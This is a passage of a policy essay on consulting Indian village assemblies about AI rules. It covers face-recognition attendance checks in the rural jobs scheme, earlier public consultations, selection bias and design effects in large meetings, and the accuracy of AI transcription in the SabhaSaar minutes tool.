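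Pressure from above also has drawbacks. Villagers may speak less freely in front of a senior official, and a government that strengthens its control over councils leaves the councils less to decide. In *Two Hundred and Fifty-Thousand Democracies*, a review of research on India's village governments, George, Rao and Sharan (2024) recommend instead giving councils more powers and improving their ability to raise their own taxes. They also note the complaint that councils merely carry out central policy.

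For roads and wells, India can let villages decide more and make higher officials answer for the rest. It can hardly let villages decide national AI rules, so villagers who gave their views would depend almost entirely on officials' replies.

A reply is also harder to enforce here, because the central ministry would be asking the question. In Kirkhalli, facilitators could go over the council's head to the subdistrict, which could threaten a visit from the capital. Only the cabinet, Parliament and the courts are above a ministry. The parliamentary committee that receives the summary of comments on a bill could ask the minister to list the villagers' requests that the bill leaves out and explain each omission. Participants in a company's consultation have no such committee, so the company would have to bind itself, for instance by letting an outside body publish the villagers' requests next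 to its response, on a date fixed before the first meeting.

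## Which AI questions villagers can answer

Village assemblies' track record is mostly in dealing with wells, roads and ration cards. When a well breaks, the families who use it can see the damage and want it repaired, and the council can pay for the work. With most AI rules, by contrast, villagers may never have seen the software, it may make little difference to their lives, and their council cannot change the rule.

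### Three differences from a broken well

Villagers can answer some questions about AI without technical knowledge, though their lack of it is the most obvious objection to asking them. They rarely have technical knowledge of dams either, but the audience at Betagery could see that the road was too narrow and that the earth from digging a check dam would widen it. Similarly, a labourer can report that a phone app failed to recognise her on three mornings without knowing how software compares two photographs. She can't judge a system she has never encountered, so the village evidence is weak for such systems.

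Few Indians know much about AI in general. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, only 14 percent of Indian adults had heard or read a lot about it. That figure includes people in cities, and it is very likely lower among rural women. India's statistics ministry found in early 2025 that about 48 percent of rural women aged 15 or over owned a mobile phone, compared with about 81 percent of rural men. Owning a phone is only a rough guide to knowing about AI, but a woman who borrows her husband's phone has less chance to try a chatbot by herself. An open discussion of AI would therefore draw mostly on what men know.

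Survey questions about awareness also miss a good deal of contact with AI. A labourer may never have heard the term even though her supervisor photographs her every working day for a face match. A harder problem to solve is that villagers can be trusted to report what happened to them, but much less to explain why. A widow who stops receiving her pension may not know whether a clerk, a missing document or a computer was responsible.

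Villagers' stake in AI questions varies more from one question to another than their knowledge does. A day's wage matters as much to a labourer as a well does, while a rule on how companies report the training of large models has little direct effect on village life. Even a serious harm may affect too few people in any one place to reach a meeting's agenda. In August 2026 about 5.7 million rural workers had not completed an identity check for the jobs scheme, which would be about 22 per village council if they were spread evenly over India's 255,000 councils. The southern meetings mostly discussed problems that many households shared, so 22 people among several thousand could easily go unheard, and officials who counted how often each topic came up would conclude that the check worked well.

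The third difference, the council's lack of power to decide, damages legitimacy the most. A council can't rewrite an app run by a ministry in Delhi the way it can mend a well, and people tire of meetings that change nothing. This does less harm to what officials can learn, because an accurate report of a failed face match is accurate whether or not the council can act on it, though fewer people will come to make such reports.

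Villagers can answer questions about how a system already in use treats people in their village from experience alone. Most adults can answer questions that require choosing between values, such as whether a machine may refuse a claim, but only after a briefing. Questions about technical standards, such as how to measure a system's errors, require training that a village meeting cannot provide.

### Face recognition and the day's wage

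The rural jobs scheme, which pays villagers for manual work on ponds, roads and similar projects, is the best documented Indian case of a system already in use. Workers have had to pass a one-time identity check (e-KYC) against Aadhaar, India's biometric identity number, and a daily face match at the worksite through a phone app called the National Mobile Monitoring System. LibTech India (2025), a group of engineers, social workers and social scientists who study public services, points out that the two checks are separate, so a worker can pass one and fail the other.

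The Wire, an Indian news site, reported the case of a man who lost three days' work in a row because the app could not match his face to the stored picture. He had worked on the scheme for over a decade and his e-KYC was complete. Field investigations in Andhra Pradesh, Telangana and Karnataka found repeated failures of this kind among workers who were at the site.

The government introduced the identity check quickly. According to The Wire, the government told states on 10 September 2025 that workers needed e-KYC to renew their job cards, and extended the requirement to all workers on 26 September. Workers had the month of October to comply, in the season when many migrate. From 1 November the app accepted attendance only from workers who had completed e-KYC. About 2.7 million names disappeared from the scheme's database between October and November, according to Madhyamam Online's *Names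 of 27 Lakh workers deleted from MGNREGS between Oct-Nov*. Some of these people had probably died, moved away or been listed twice, so the total is not a count of wrongful removals.

Deccan Chronicle reported that workdays in Andhra Pradesh fell by 13.6 percent after e-KYC became mandatory. But e-KYC can explain little of the fall, because the figures, which come from LibTech India, cover April to September 2025, and most of that period came before the mandate. The poorest groups were hit hardest, with falls of 18.7 percent for the Scheduled Castes and 17 percent for the Scheduled Tribes, compared with 11.3 percent for other groups. LibTech India's 2026 tracker report lists the digital checks among the scheme's difficulties, alongside tight budgets, but does not isolate their effect on employment.

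When the new law replaced the old scheme on 1 July 2026, official guidance kept existing cards valid for workers who had completed e-KYC. But LibTech India (2026) found that in some places workers who could not complete e-KYC or the face match were denied work. The reasons included faulty devices, poor connections, too few trained staff, and workers being away from the village during a verification drive. At the end of August, the central government relaxed the requirement for the 5.7 million workers who had not met it, according to the Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam (2026).

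The government has good reason to check attendance, because officials and contractors have long claimed wages for people who never worked. The check has not stopped them. Webindia123's *Over 2 lakh cases of photo duplication detected in Rajasthan's Jaisalmer district* (2026) reports about 256,000 duplicated photographs in Rajasthan's face-match records. Jaisalmer had 205,000 of them, nearly nine-tenths from six places. Investigators suspect that someone cloned the official app, and that the clone let users upload old photographs from outside the 50-metre zone around each worksite. When five teams visited, they found neither workers nor work in most areas. People living nearby could have told inspectors that nobody was working there.

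So the same system has turned away people who came to work and paid out for people who did not. Officials responded with a more secure version of the app, which the rural development minister launched in October and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras helped to develop, according to Odisha Diary's *Shri Shivraj Singh Chouhan Launches Enhanced NMMS App Version* (2026). A Telugu newspaper report, Andhrajyothy's *ఉపాధి హామీలో ఏఐ వెరిఫికేషన్‌* (2026), describes the change as a move to AI-based verification. Better software may well catch copied photographs, but it will help the man who lost three days' work only if somebody also measures how often it rejects genuine workers.

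Households have also needed Aadhaar biometric authentication for subsidised cooking gas since 1 October 2026, according to Burt (2026) in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory*. A critic writing on the constitutional law blog I-CONnect argues that face recognition in nutrition services should be an optional aid, because a system error or a weak signal can leave a child without food.

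### What the new jobs law provides

The new Act, *The Viksit Bharat—Guarantee for Rozgar And Ajeevika Mission (Gramin)* (India Code, 2025), guarantees each rural household 125 days of work a year, up from 100. It mentions AI only twice, in the preamble and in a list of objectives, both times as a tool for planning, audits and reducing the risk of fraud. It doesn't define AI or limit its use. According to an official description in July, AI would have a supporting role, picking out possible irregularities and trends but not automatically approving or rejecting projects (Hindustan Times, *AI to drive planning, audits, fraud detection under VB-G RAM G*, 2026).

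Biometric checks have a firmer legal basis. Section 24 requires biometric authentication of workers "in such manner, as may be specified by the Central Government", and a schedule requires biometric attendance every day at every worksite. When the government makes rules under the Act, it must first publish a draft and afterwards lay the rules before Parliament. But it can apparently "specify" how a face match works without doing either. The system that decides whether a labourer gets paid for the day may therefore be exempt from even the limited written consultation that India requires for ordinary rules.

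The Act also gives workers some protection. Officials may cancel a household's job card only if it is a duplicate, the whole household has moved away for good, or all its adult members have died. A failed face match is not a ground for cancellation. But the Act has no similar list of grounds for removing one worker's name from a card. Cards expire after three years, and renewal requires "due verification", which the Act does not define. In 2025, e-KYC first became compulsory at renewal.

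A worker may complain orally and must get a dated acknowledgement. Officials have seven working days to enquire and fifteen days to settle the complaint. If they don't settle it in time, it moves automatically to the next level. The gram sabha must also carry out a social audit, a public check of the scheme's works and spending, at least once every six months. The council must give it the attendance rolls, bills, digital records and photographs. An agency report on LatestLY that defends the Act describes the technology as an aid rather than a barrier, and cites these audits as community oversight.

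### An agenda item on the attendance app

The social audit is the natural place to ask villagers about face recognition, because the records are already there and the labourers have a reason to come. The agenda item could be "Whose attendance did the app get wrong in the last six months?" The council secretary would read out the number of days recorded for each worker at each site. Workers would confirm or correct the number, and their co-workers would support or dispute what they said. A clerk would keep separate counts of workdays the app missed and workdays it recorded for people who hadn't worked.

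The meeting could then discuss what a supervisor should do when the match fails. The supervisor could try again an hour later, accept the word of two fellow workers, or use a paper register. Labourers know the drawbacks of each option. A paper register is easy to pad with false names, and two fellow workers may want a share of the wage. The labourers' answer would be more useful to the ministry than an opinion on whether AI is good or bad.

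Some of the people who matter most would be missing. Migrants often missed the verification drives, and villagers named them more often than any other group as absent from gram sabhas. Organisers would need to phone people whose names had disappeared since the last audit. They would also need to give villagers a private way to report false attendance, since in a place like Jaisalmer the people responsible might be sitting at the front of the meeting.

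Chatbots are harder to judge. PIB's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Rural India* (2026), a government briefing, describes Kisan e-Mitra, an assistant that answers farmers' questions about government schemes, and systems that use satellite, weather and soil data to advise farmers. A labourer knows by evening whether the app has recorded her, but a farmer who follows advice on sowing and loses the crop may never know whether the advice, the seed or the rain was to blame. At a meeting, someone could at least ask the assistant a question aloud in the local dialect, and the farmers could decide whether it had understood them and whether they could act on the answer.

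The same briefing describes Suman Sakhi, a WhatsApp chatbot in Madhya Pradesh that gives women information about pregnancy and newborn babies. In February 2026, support for several languages and a way to make complaints were still planned. Few women would discuss such a chatbot in front of the whole village, so a self-help group meeting without men would be a better place to discuss it. The gram sabha can more easily judge SabhaSaar, which uses AI to write minutes from recordings of the assembly's meetings. If the secretary reads the draft aloud before villagers go home, they can hear whether it left out what they said.

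### May a machine refuse a claim?

Experiencing a failed face match does not settle what the rule should be, because every setting trades one error for another. The software scores how alike two photographs are, and somebody chooses the minimum score that counts as a match. A stricter setting stops more impostors but also turns away more genuine workers. Engineers can measure this trade-off, but they have no special authority on how many honest workers should lose a day's pay to stop one false claim.

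An agenda item on this might read: "When a computer rejects a claim for work or a pension, who may overrule it, and who must explain the decision?" It needs a briefing of perhaps fifteen minutes, which could begin with an invented example in which 50 of 1,000 claims are false. A strict machine stops 45 of the false claims but also refuses 30 honest people, while a lenient one stops 25 false claims and refuses 5 honest people. The presenter would also describe what an official can do with a flagged claim and how long that takes. People would then split into small groups, as they did in Kerala, with women in groups of their own.

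The groups should discuss cases before principles. One case could be whether an old man whose face no longer matches his photograph should get his wage today while somebody checks, or wait until the check is over. People who have waited for wages can say what a week's delay does to a family. They may also notice gaps in a promise that humans will make the final decision, since an officer with 300 flagged claims and one afternoon will probably accept nearly all the computer's suggestions. The Act allows a worker to complain orally but requires officials to send the result in writing, on paper or digitally. A village meeting would probably notice sooner than a committee of lawyers that a written result is little use to somebody who can't read.

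Organisers should report the reasons and disagreements from such a meeting rather than a percentage in favour, because opinions formed in an afternoon depend on the briefing and could change with a different example. The meeting adds considerations from people who would be harmed by a mistake. India's AI guidelines, as PIB summarises them, already call for safeguards in welfare schemes where automated tools influence who gets what.

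Questions for villagers should not be limited to welfare. Whether a company may build a system that its own engineers cannot reliably control is also a choice between values, and villagers have as much at stake in it as anyone. But they would have no local records to check and no day's wage to compare, so nearly everything they knew about the question would come from the briefing. A small group can work through that briefing over several days, but a two-hour open meeting that also covers the accounts and the housing list cannot.

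### Technical standards

A ministry standard for testing face recognition before it is used at worksites would have to specify how many photographs to test, how to report errors for different groups of people, and how certain the results must be. A gram sabha vote on these points would show only whom the audience trusted, and the village evidence doesn't support holding one.

Villagers can still improve such a standard by describing the conditions the test should copy. A meeting could ask workers when the camera fails. They might mention noon glare, dust, sweat, a headscarf, a cheap phone with a cracked lens, a photograph from ten years ago, or a site with no signal. Engineers who tested only clear indoor portraits would miss most of this. The meeting would send the list to the people writing the standard, who would choose the statistics.

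Village experience is of little help in designing some parts of a technical standard, such as a hidden marker in an AI-generated video that has to survive copying between platforms. But a few dozen villagers could show in an hour whether people understand the visible label. Sending the entire standard to 255,000 gram sabhas would waste a great many working days and could let organisers claim public approval for something the public could not judge.

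### The farmers' jury of 2001

Ordinary people in India have been consulted about unfamiliar technology before. In June 2001 a jury of nineteen people, mostly poor farmers from Dalit and indigenous communities, met for several days in Medak district, then in Andhra Pradesh. (Dalits are members of the castes once treated as untouchable.) At the event, called Prajateerpu (Telugu for "people's verdict"), they considered the state government's plan to modernise farming by 2020. The plan involved larger farms, more machinery, genetically modified crops and far fewer people working on the land.

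The jurors watched videos of three possible futures: the government's plan, farming for organic export markets, and a more self-reliant local economy. They then questioned witnesses, including officials, scientists and people from business and campaign groups. The jury rejected most of the government's plan, including genetically modified crops and the movement of people off the land, and asked for support for local farming and local control of resources.

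Michel Pimbert and Tom Wakeford, who helped to run the jury, published its report in 2002 through two British research institutes. Officials in India from Britain's aid department, which gave money to the Andhra Pradesh government, complained about the report's methods, and the institutes took it off their websites for a time. Critics questioned whether the organisers had chosen the jurors, scenarios and witnesses fairly, since one of the organisers, the Deccan Development Society, campaigned against genetically modified crops. Defenders replied that an independent panel had overseen the proceedings, and that the organisers had deliberately favoured jurors whom the planners had never asked.

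Nineteen jurors could not show what share of the state's farmers opposed the plan, and sympathetic organisers can tilt a briefing without meaning to. But the jury did show that farmers with little schooling could question experts for days and give reasons for a verdict. The donor that complained was not neutral either, since it had money in the plan. Anybody briefing villagers on AI should expect the same dispute and prepare for it by having both a critic and a supporter of the system approve the materials beforehand, and by publishing those materials with the results.

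### The brinjal hearings of 2010

The dispute over Bt brinjal, an aubergine with a bacterial gene that protects it from insects, led to a much larger public consultation. A government committee approved the crop for commercial growing in October 2009. The environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, published the expert report behind the approval, invited written comments, and held seven public hearings in January and February 2010. About 8,000 people attended, including farmers, scientists, seed company staff, consumers and activists.

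The hearings took place in large cities such as Kolkata, Hyderabad and Bangalore, so they drew only people with the time and money to travel, most of whom already held firm opinions. The main document was a technical report that few farmers could have read. But India had allowed cotton with a similar gene since 2002, so many farmers could talk about seed prices, pests and yields from experience.

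On 9 February 2010 Ramesh suspended the crop's release, and the moratorium was still in place more than a decade later. His written decision cited the lack of scientific consensus, opposition from state governments and public unease. Scientists who supported the crop complained that noisy hearings had counted for more than evidence. How much the hearings mattered is hard to say, since the states that grew most of the brinjal opposed the crop anyway. But unlike India's recent AI consultations, the hearings had a minister who answered in public with reasons that people could dispute.

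### The refusal at Niyamgiri

The strongest precedent is a court case about a mine in the Niyamgiri hills of Odisha. Vedanta, a London-listed company, wanted the bauxite there for a refinery it had built below the hills. The Dongria Kondh, a tribal people who live in the hills, regard the mountain as the seat of their god. The environment ministry refused permission in 2010, and the state's mining corporation went to court. In April 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the gram sabhas should first consider whether the mine would violate the villagers' religious and community rights under a 2006 law on forest dwellers. The Court said that a judge should attend each meeting and that the company and the government should not influence the assemblies.

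The state government chose twelve villages, though campaigners objected that many more villages in the hills had a claim. Between July and August 2013, all twelve voted against the mine. The villagers did not need a long briefing, because they could see the refinery and knew the hills better than any official. The ministry refused the mine again in January 2014, and in 2016 the Supreme Court rejected the corporation's attempt to have the meetings held again.

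The villagers' refusal counted because a law gave them rights in the forest and a court told the ministry to consider what the assemblies said, though the ministry still made the final decision. The court had also asked the villagers a question they were uniquely able to answer, rather than whether India needed more aluminium.

No law gives a gram sabha comparable rights over software. The closest is the social audit under the new jobs law, which requires a block-level official to ensure that "timely and appropriate action" follows the assembly's findings. An assembly could use the audit to establish that forty people worked on a pond but the app recorded thirty-four. The official would then have to deal with the six workers' missing wages, although the ministry would still control the app's settings.

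## From village meetings to a national finding

A social audit can establish how many workers an attendance app missed at one pond, but a ministry writing a rule for the whole country needs to know how common such failures are and what rural Indians want done about them. India could hold the same discussion in many villages more easily than almost any other country, since officials scheduled more than 242,000 gram sabhas for a single day in October 2026. The combined results would still leave out the people in every village who stay at home.

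### Why more meetings do not help

Suppose that 10 percent of a village's adults come to a meeting about a proposed AI rule. Sixty percent of those who come support the rule, but only 40 percent of those who stay at home do. These are assumed figures, since the real gap is unknown for any AI rule in India. Support in the whole village is then a tenth of 60 plus nine-tenths of 40, or 42 percent. The meeting shows 60 percent, so it is wrong by 18 points. In general, if *a* is the share of people who attend:

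error = (1 − *a*) × (support among attendees − support among absentees)

The number of villages does not appear in the formula, so if turnout and the gap are the same everywhere, the error is 18 points whether ten villages meet or 242,000. The typical error of a random sample, by contrast, shrinks as the sample grows. When true support is 42 percent, a random sample of eight people is typically wrong by about 17 points. The meetings are therefore about as good a guide to opinion as a random sample of eight people, however many meetings take place.

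The statistician Xiao-Li Meng showed the general version of this result in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018). The error of any sample average is exactly the product of three numbers. The first is the correlation between being in the sample and holding the opinion. The second is √((1 − *f*)/*f*), where *f* is the share of the population in the sample. The third is the standard deviation of people's opinions, which measures how much they differ. In the village example, the three numbers are 0.122, 3 and 0.494, so the error is 0.18.

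A random draw keeps the correlation between taking part and holding a given opinion close to zero, because chance doesn't depend on opinion. When people select themselves, the correlation can move away from zero, and in a large population even a tiny correlation matters. In a big survey before the 2016 US election, Trump's supporters were slightly less likely than others to report their choice, a correlation of about −0.005. Meng calculated that, with this correlation, answers from 2.3 million people would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400. The proportional loss would be even greater in a population as large as India's.

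Large totals also make the wrong answer look precise. If 100 people came to each of the 242,000 meetings, 24 million would have taken part. The usual formula for a random sample would put the margin of error at about 0.02 percentage points, while the real error would be about 19. Meng writes, "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A derivation in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) shows that if the sample grows while the share of people taking part stays the same, as happens when organisers add villages, quadrupling the sample doubles the error relative to the poll's own standard error.

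Higher turnout reduces the error, but slowly. If every village met Haryana's 40 percent quorum and the gap stayed at 20 points, the error would be 12 points, about the same as for a random sample of 17 people. At 90 percent turnout, the error would fall to 2 points, about the same as for a random sample of 600.

The size of the gap matters just as much. If attendees and absentees differed by only 4 points, a 10 percent turnout would produce an error of 3.6 points, small enough for many purposes. But nobody at the meeting can tell whether the gap is 4 points or 20. As Meng points out, a sample contains no direct information about its own selection, because everyone in it took part. To measure the gap, organisers would have to ask people who stayed away. Since absentees make up nine-tenths of the village in this example, a good random sample of them would supply most of the national estimate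 by itself.

Another common remedy is to weight the answers, for instance by counting each labourer's answer twice if labourers are half as common at the meeting as in the village. This works if the labourers who come think like the labourers who don't. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that the usual calculation of how much information remains after weighting does not account for that assumption.

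### What large, skewed samples can still do

There is a reasonable case for large samples even when they are skewed. In 2021 researchers showed that two very large US surveys had overestimated COVID-19 vaccination rates, while a much smaller conventional poll was more accurate. *Big data, big problems* (2021) replied that the large surveys had other purposes, such as tracking trends and deciding where to send resources, and that Meng's measure does not help judge whether a survey suits those purposes.

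The same argument could apply to gram sabhas. If attendees overstate support for a rule by 18 points in every district, the difference between two districts is still correct. A ministry could also learn from a sudden rise in complaints about the attendance app in one block, even if it could not tell what share of workers had a complaint.

Comparing village meetings in different places works only if attendance is skewed in a similar way in each, and the evidence on women's attendance suggests that it isn't. Suppose 70 percent of women and 40 percent of men favour a rule everywhere in India, and those who attend think like others of their sex. In Tamil Nadu, where women were 58 percent of those attending, a show of hands would find 57 percent in favour. In the Birbhum villages without a reserved presidency, where women were 6.9 percent, it would find 42 percent. A ministry comparing the two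 would see a regional difference of 15 points that does not exist.

### Counting speeches instead of people

Measuring support from a transcript can skew the result again. On the same assumptions, and with equal numbers of women and men, true support in the village is 55 percent. The Tamil Nadu show of hands comes close, at 57. But women there had only about a third of the floor time. If the organisers measured support by how much people said for and against, they would add a third of women's 70 percent to two-thirds of men's 40 percent and get 50 percent. The village would appear evenly split even though most people in the room and most people at home were in favour.

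Organisers can easily fix part of this. They can take a vote by ballot or show of hands, count women and men separately, and weight each result by that group's share of the population, which in this example gives exactly 55 percent. They can't do the same with an ordinary transcript, because it doesn't record the opinions of people who didn't speak.

### Neighbours tend to agree

Even a perfectly random sample loses information if its members all come from a few villages. People in one village share a road, a council president and a phone signal, so the second person interviewed there adds less than a person from somewhere else. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

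design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

Here *m* is the number of people from each village, and *ρ* (rho) measures how alike answers are within a village, from 0 if they are no more alike than strangers' answers to 1 if everybody gives the same answer. Dividing the number of people interviewed by the design effect gives the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise.

Suppose an organisation can afford 16,000 interviews and *ρ* is 0.05. With 160 people from each of 100 villages, the design effect is 8.95, so the 16,000 interviews count as about 1,790 independent ones. With 16 people from each of 1,000 villages, the design effect is 1.75, and they count as about 9,140. The value of *ρ* will differ between questions, so the table also shows a lower and a higher value.

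| Assumed *ρ* | 160 people in each of 100 villages count as | 16 people in each of 1,000 villages count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6,180 | 13,910 |
| 0.05 | 1,790 | 9,140 |
| 0.20 | 490 | 4,000 |

Interviewing more people in the same villages soon adds little information. At a *ρ* of 0.05, 100 villages can never count as more than 2,000 people, even if interviewers speak to every adult. Two people from each of 1,000 villages would count as about 1,900, slightly more than 160 people from each of 100 villages. Travel is expensive, so two interviews per village is rarely practical, but ten or twenty is usually a sensible compromise.

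The value of *ρ* would probably be high for the attendance app, because a missing phone signal affects every worker at a site. It would be lower for a question about whether a company may build a system that its engineers cannot control. Discussion could raise *ρ* for any question, since everyone at a meeting hears the same briefing from the same facilitator.

Spreading the sample out also makes results for single states possible. If the 1,000 villages were divided equally among India's 28 states, each state would have about 570 interviews, which would give about as much precision as 330 independent ones. The margin of error would be a little over 5 points, small enough to detect a large difference between Bihar and Kerala but not a slight one.

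Choosing more villages reduces the design effect but not the selection error. Selection error remains a very serious problem for a plan to hold gram sabhas across the country, even though the design effect is almost no problem at that scale.

### From a recording to minutes

Even with selection bias, villagers' own reports and reasons would still be worth collecting. The government can already turn them into text with SabhaSaar, an AI tool for writing meeting minutes that the Ministry of Panchayati Raj launched on 14 August 2025. SabhaSaar relies on Bhashini, the government's platform for translating and transcribing Indian languages.

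At the Delhi summit, the ministry's Alok Prem Nagar explained the reason for such tools. He had once sat on the stage at a Karnataka gram sabha for about 45 minutes and "didn't understand a thing", according to dig.watch's *Nepal Engagement Session* (2026), a mislabelled transcript of the summit session. SabhaSaar came out of a survey of about 8,000 council secretaries by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, in which 65 percent said that holding and recording meetings took up a large part of their time.

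Someone records the meeting, usually on a phone, and can upload the file later from another device if the village has a poor connection. Bhashini turns the speech into English text. An AI model then writes structured minutes in English, Bhashini translates the minutes into the local language, and an official corrects the draft. A villager's complaint passes through a transcription, two translations and a summary before anyone in the village can check it. If a ministry compiled its findings from the English version, the villagers would have checked a different text from the one the ministry used.

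Use of the tool grew quickly, from 12,667 councils on 15 August 2025 to 77,198 on 2 October, according to Construction World. By 4 February 2026, 115,115 councils, nearly 43 percent of the total, had produced minutes with it at least once, according to a minister's reply to Parliament reported in Tech Observer's *Over 1.15 lakh gram panchayats adopt AI-based SabhaSaar platform* (2026). The moderator at the Delhi summit gave the same number as a count of meetings, which would imply much less use. In the national study of low participation, Bhanja puts use at 48.9 percent of councils, close to the official figure, though the study's councils were not typical.

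Adoption also varies by state. More than 99 percent of councils in Tamil Nadu and Odisha had used SabhaSaar by February, so the average elsewhere was below 43 percent. A ministry that searched the minutes for villagers' views on AI would find minutes from nearly every council in those two states but from a minority in the rest of India. Councils that lack equipment would also be missing from the search. Bhanja's study put the average availability of digital infrastructure for gram sabhas at 48.2 percent.

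The tool originally handled 13 languages. It now covers 23, according to IANS's *eGramSwaraj routes over Rs 3 lakh crore*, which are the 22 listed in the constitution plus English. Many others are left out, including Gondi and Kuvi. Kuvi is the language of the Dongria Kondh, whose assemblies refused the mine at Niyamgiri. The government has a separate platform for tribal languages, Adi Vaani, which PIB describes as a translation tool for public services and for preserving endangered languages.

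### How many words the software gets wrong

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of words the software gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number spoken. Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues (2026), in *Voice of India*, compared 14 systems on 536 hours of unscripted phone conversations in 15 languages. Spelling varies a good deal in Indian languages, so they did not count harmless variants as errors. Josh Talks' *How Well Does Microsoft Speech-to-Text Understand Indian Speech?* (August 2026) gave results from the same benchmark for a system called Indic Transcribe Core.

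| Language | Lowest word error rate, April 2026 | Indic Transcribe Core, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Bengali | 6.1% | 4.3% |
| Marathi | 9.4% | 5.7% |
| Tamil | 14.2% | 9.0% |
| Chhattisgarhi | 17.2% | 13.6% |
| Bhojpuri | 18.4% | 13.3% |
| Malayalam | 18.9% | 11.5% |

The systems are improving fast. But they still made nearly four times as many errors with speakers of Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi, which many official lists treat as forms of Hindi, as with speakers of standard Hindi. In Maithili, a language of Bihar that SabhaSaar now covers, the best system in April got about a quarter of the words wrong. The benchmark's speakers had joined an online platform and passed a screening task, so probably few of them were villagers who don't use smartphones.

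Speech recognition is harder at a gram sabha than on a phone call. For *Vimarsha*, Bhogale, Anand and colleagues (2026) recorded about 5,100 people in 356 districts, in all 22 listed languages, and added difficult audio from internet videos with background noise. The best systems got about 10 to 15 percent of words wrong in the field recordings and 27 to 34 percent in the noisy audio. At Betagery people talked over one another, and at Belakuni an officer read out accounts for hours. SabhaSaar's error rate at meetings like Betagery's is probably closer to the noisy figure.

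If each word has the same, independent chance of error, a ten-word sentence comes through without errors 60 percent of the time at a 5 percent error rate, 20 percent of the time at 15 percent, and 3 percent of the time at 30 percent. Real errors come in clusters, so more sentences than this would have no errors. Many errors are also trivial, but losing the word "not" from a complaint reverses its meaning.

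In *Vimarsha*, the strongest speech recognition model had error rates of 55 percent in Koppal and 52 percent in Gadag, both in north Karnataka, compared with 18 percent in Hassan, in the south of the state. Each figure comes from roughly ten Kannada speakers, so the ranking of districts is unreliable, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance alone. Facilitators once spent two years trying to get poor villagers in north Karnataka to speak at meetings, and speech recognition would now lose much of what such people said.

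Every system did badly on very slow or halting speech, and even the best got about two-thirds of the words wrong. Short remarks were also harder than long ones in both benchmarks. A woman who hesitates in front of an official, or shouts one sentence about a ration card from the back, is therefore more likely to be missing from the record than the official who replies with a fluent speech. The systems did worst with migrants. In *Voice of India*, Bhogale and colleagues found error rates of 55 to 65 percent for Chhattisgarhi speakers living in Tamil Nadu.

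Some of the results are reassuring. The software was slightly more accurate for women than for men, and income made little difference. In *Vimarsha*, the strongest model's score varied by less than two points with age, sex, and whether the speaker came from a town or a village.

Neither study tested SabhaSaar, and the ministry appears to have published no accuracy test of its own. The two benchmarks are not fully independent. Bhashini paid for *Vimarsha*, and two of its authors work for Sarvam AI, which sells two of the systems it compares. The strongest model came from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, where other researchers from both studies work. Bias is a small worry, though, because the published results are unflattering to all of these systems. A test on real gram sabha recordings, by people with no stake in the tool, would be more useful than another benchmark.

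### What minutes leave out

SabhaSaar produces minutes that list attendance, resolutions and action points. This gives a council secretary the record of decisions they need, but it is less suited to gathering public input, because the most useful remark may not lead to a decision. At Betagery, the minutes would record a check dam, a site and an agreement to widen the road, but they might well omit the villager who did not want the dam.

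Anyone summarizing a meeting also has to decide what is important. Officials did two-thirds of the talking in the southern recordings, so a summary that gave space in proportion to speech would mostly report what officials said.

Summaries of summaries lose even more. Suppose that in each of 1,000 villages one labourer reports that the attendance app rejected her, and that each village's summary keeps only the five most-discussed subjects. Water, roads, housing, pensions and the school could easily fill all five places, and a national summary made from these would then omit the app despite the 1,000 complaints. A search of the full transcripts would find most of the complaints, so a national analysis should start from the transcripts.

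Sarabi, who advises the state of California on its public engagement programme, is more optimistic. *How AI Can Unlock Public Wisdom and Revitalize Democratic Governance* (Sarabi, 2025) describes how Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. A city without a large budget would normally have reduced them to a few quotations and vague themes. The analysis informed both the city council and a civic assembly, which agreed on 22 recommendations. Language models have improved a great deal since then and could probably sort a million village complaints by subject more consistently than a team of clerks.

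But the people of Fort Collins had written their own responses. An analysis of gram sabhas would start from a machine transcript, and a better language model can't restore a sentence that the transcription lost. It might even hide the loss by turning a garbled passage into a fluent one. Sarabi also warns that AI can misinterpret public input or invent content, and that the public should be able to trace each theme back to the comments behind it. For a gram sabha, that would mean linking each line of the national report to the moment in the recording where somebody said it.

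The organisers could test the summaries by choosing 100 recordings at random and having people who speak the local language write down what each villager asked for. They could then check how many of these requests appear in the minutes, separately for women and men and for each language. With four requests from each meeting, they could estimate the share recorded in the minutes to within about 5 percentage points. This would take a few weeks and should happen before anyone uses the minutes to draw conclusions about public opinion.

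Officials can edit SabhaSaar's draft minutes before approving them. This is the main safeguard against errors, but it also lets a secretary delete an embarrassing complaint. In Kudayathur, members used to add decisions to the minute book after the meeting. Such changes would be easier to detect with SabhaSaar if the ministry kept the first draft and let villagers compare it with the final version.

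According to Tech Observer, the government processes the recordings on its own systems, with no outside service providers. This protects villagers from companies, but a labourer who criticises a government app at a recorded meeting is still giving her criticism to the government that runs the app. Organisers should offer a way to speak off the record, even though those remarks would be harder to check.

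### Three ways to ask the country

A ministry could hold open meetings everywhere, interview a random sample of people, or recruit citizens' assemblies by lot in a sample of villages and send some of their members to a national assembly. What each design would involve is set out below. All the numbers except the number of gram sabhas are assumptions.

| | Open meetings everywhere | Sample survey | Assemblies by lot |
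|---|---|---|---|
| Villages or councils | 242,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| People | 24.2 million, at 100 per meeting | 16,000 | 2,400, of whom 150 go on to a national assembly |
| Time given | 15 minutes on AI | 1 hour | 2 days in the village, 6 more for the national members |
| Days of participants' time | 756,000, unpaid | 2,000, paid | 5,700, paid |
| Margin of error from chance alone | Under 0.1 points | 1 point | 3 points |
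| Error from people who don't take part | 19 points | 4 points | 10 points |
| Replies owed | 242,000 villages | 1 published reply | 100 villages, about 500 recommendations |

The margins use a *ρ* of 0.05. The error from absence uses the same 20-point gap as before between people who take part and people who don't. The assumed participation rates are about 3 or 4 percent of adults for the open meetings, 80 percent for the survey, and half of those invited for an assembly. The real gap would differ among the three designs, but using one figure makes them easier to compare.

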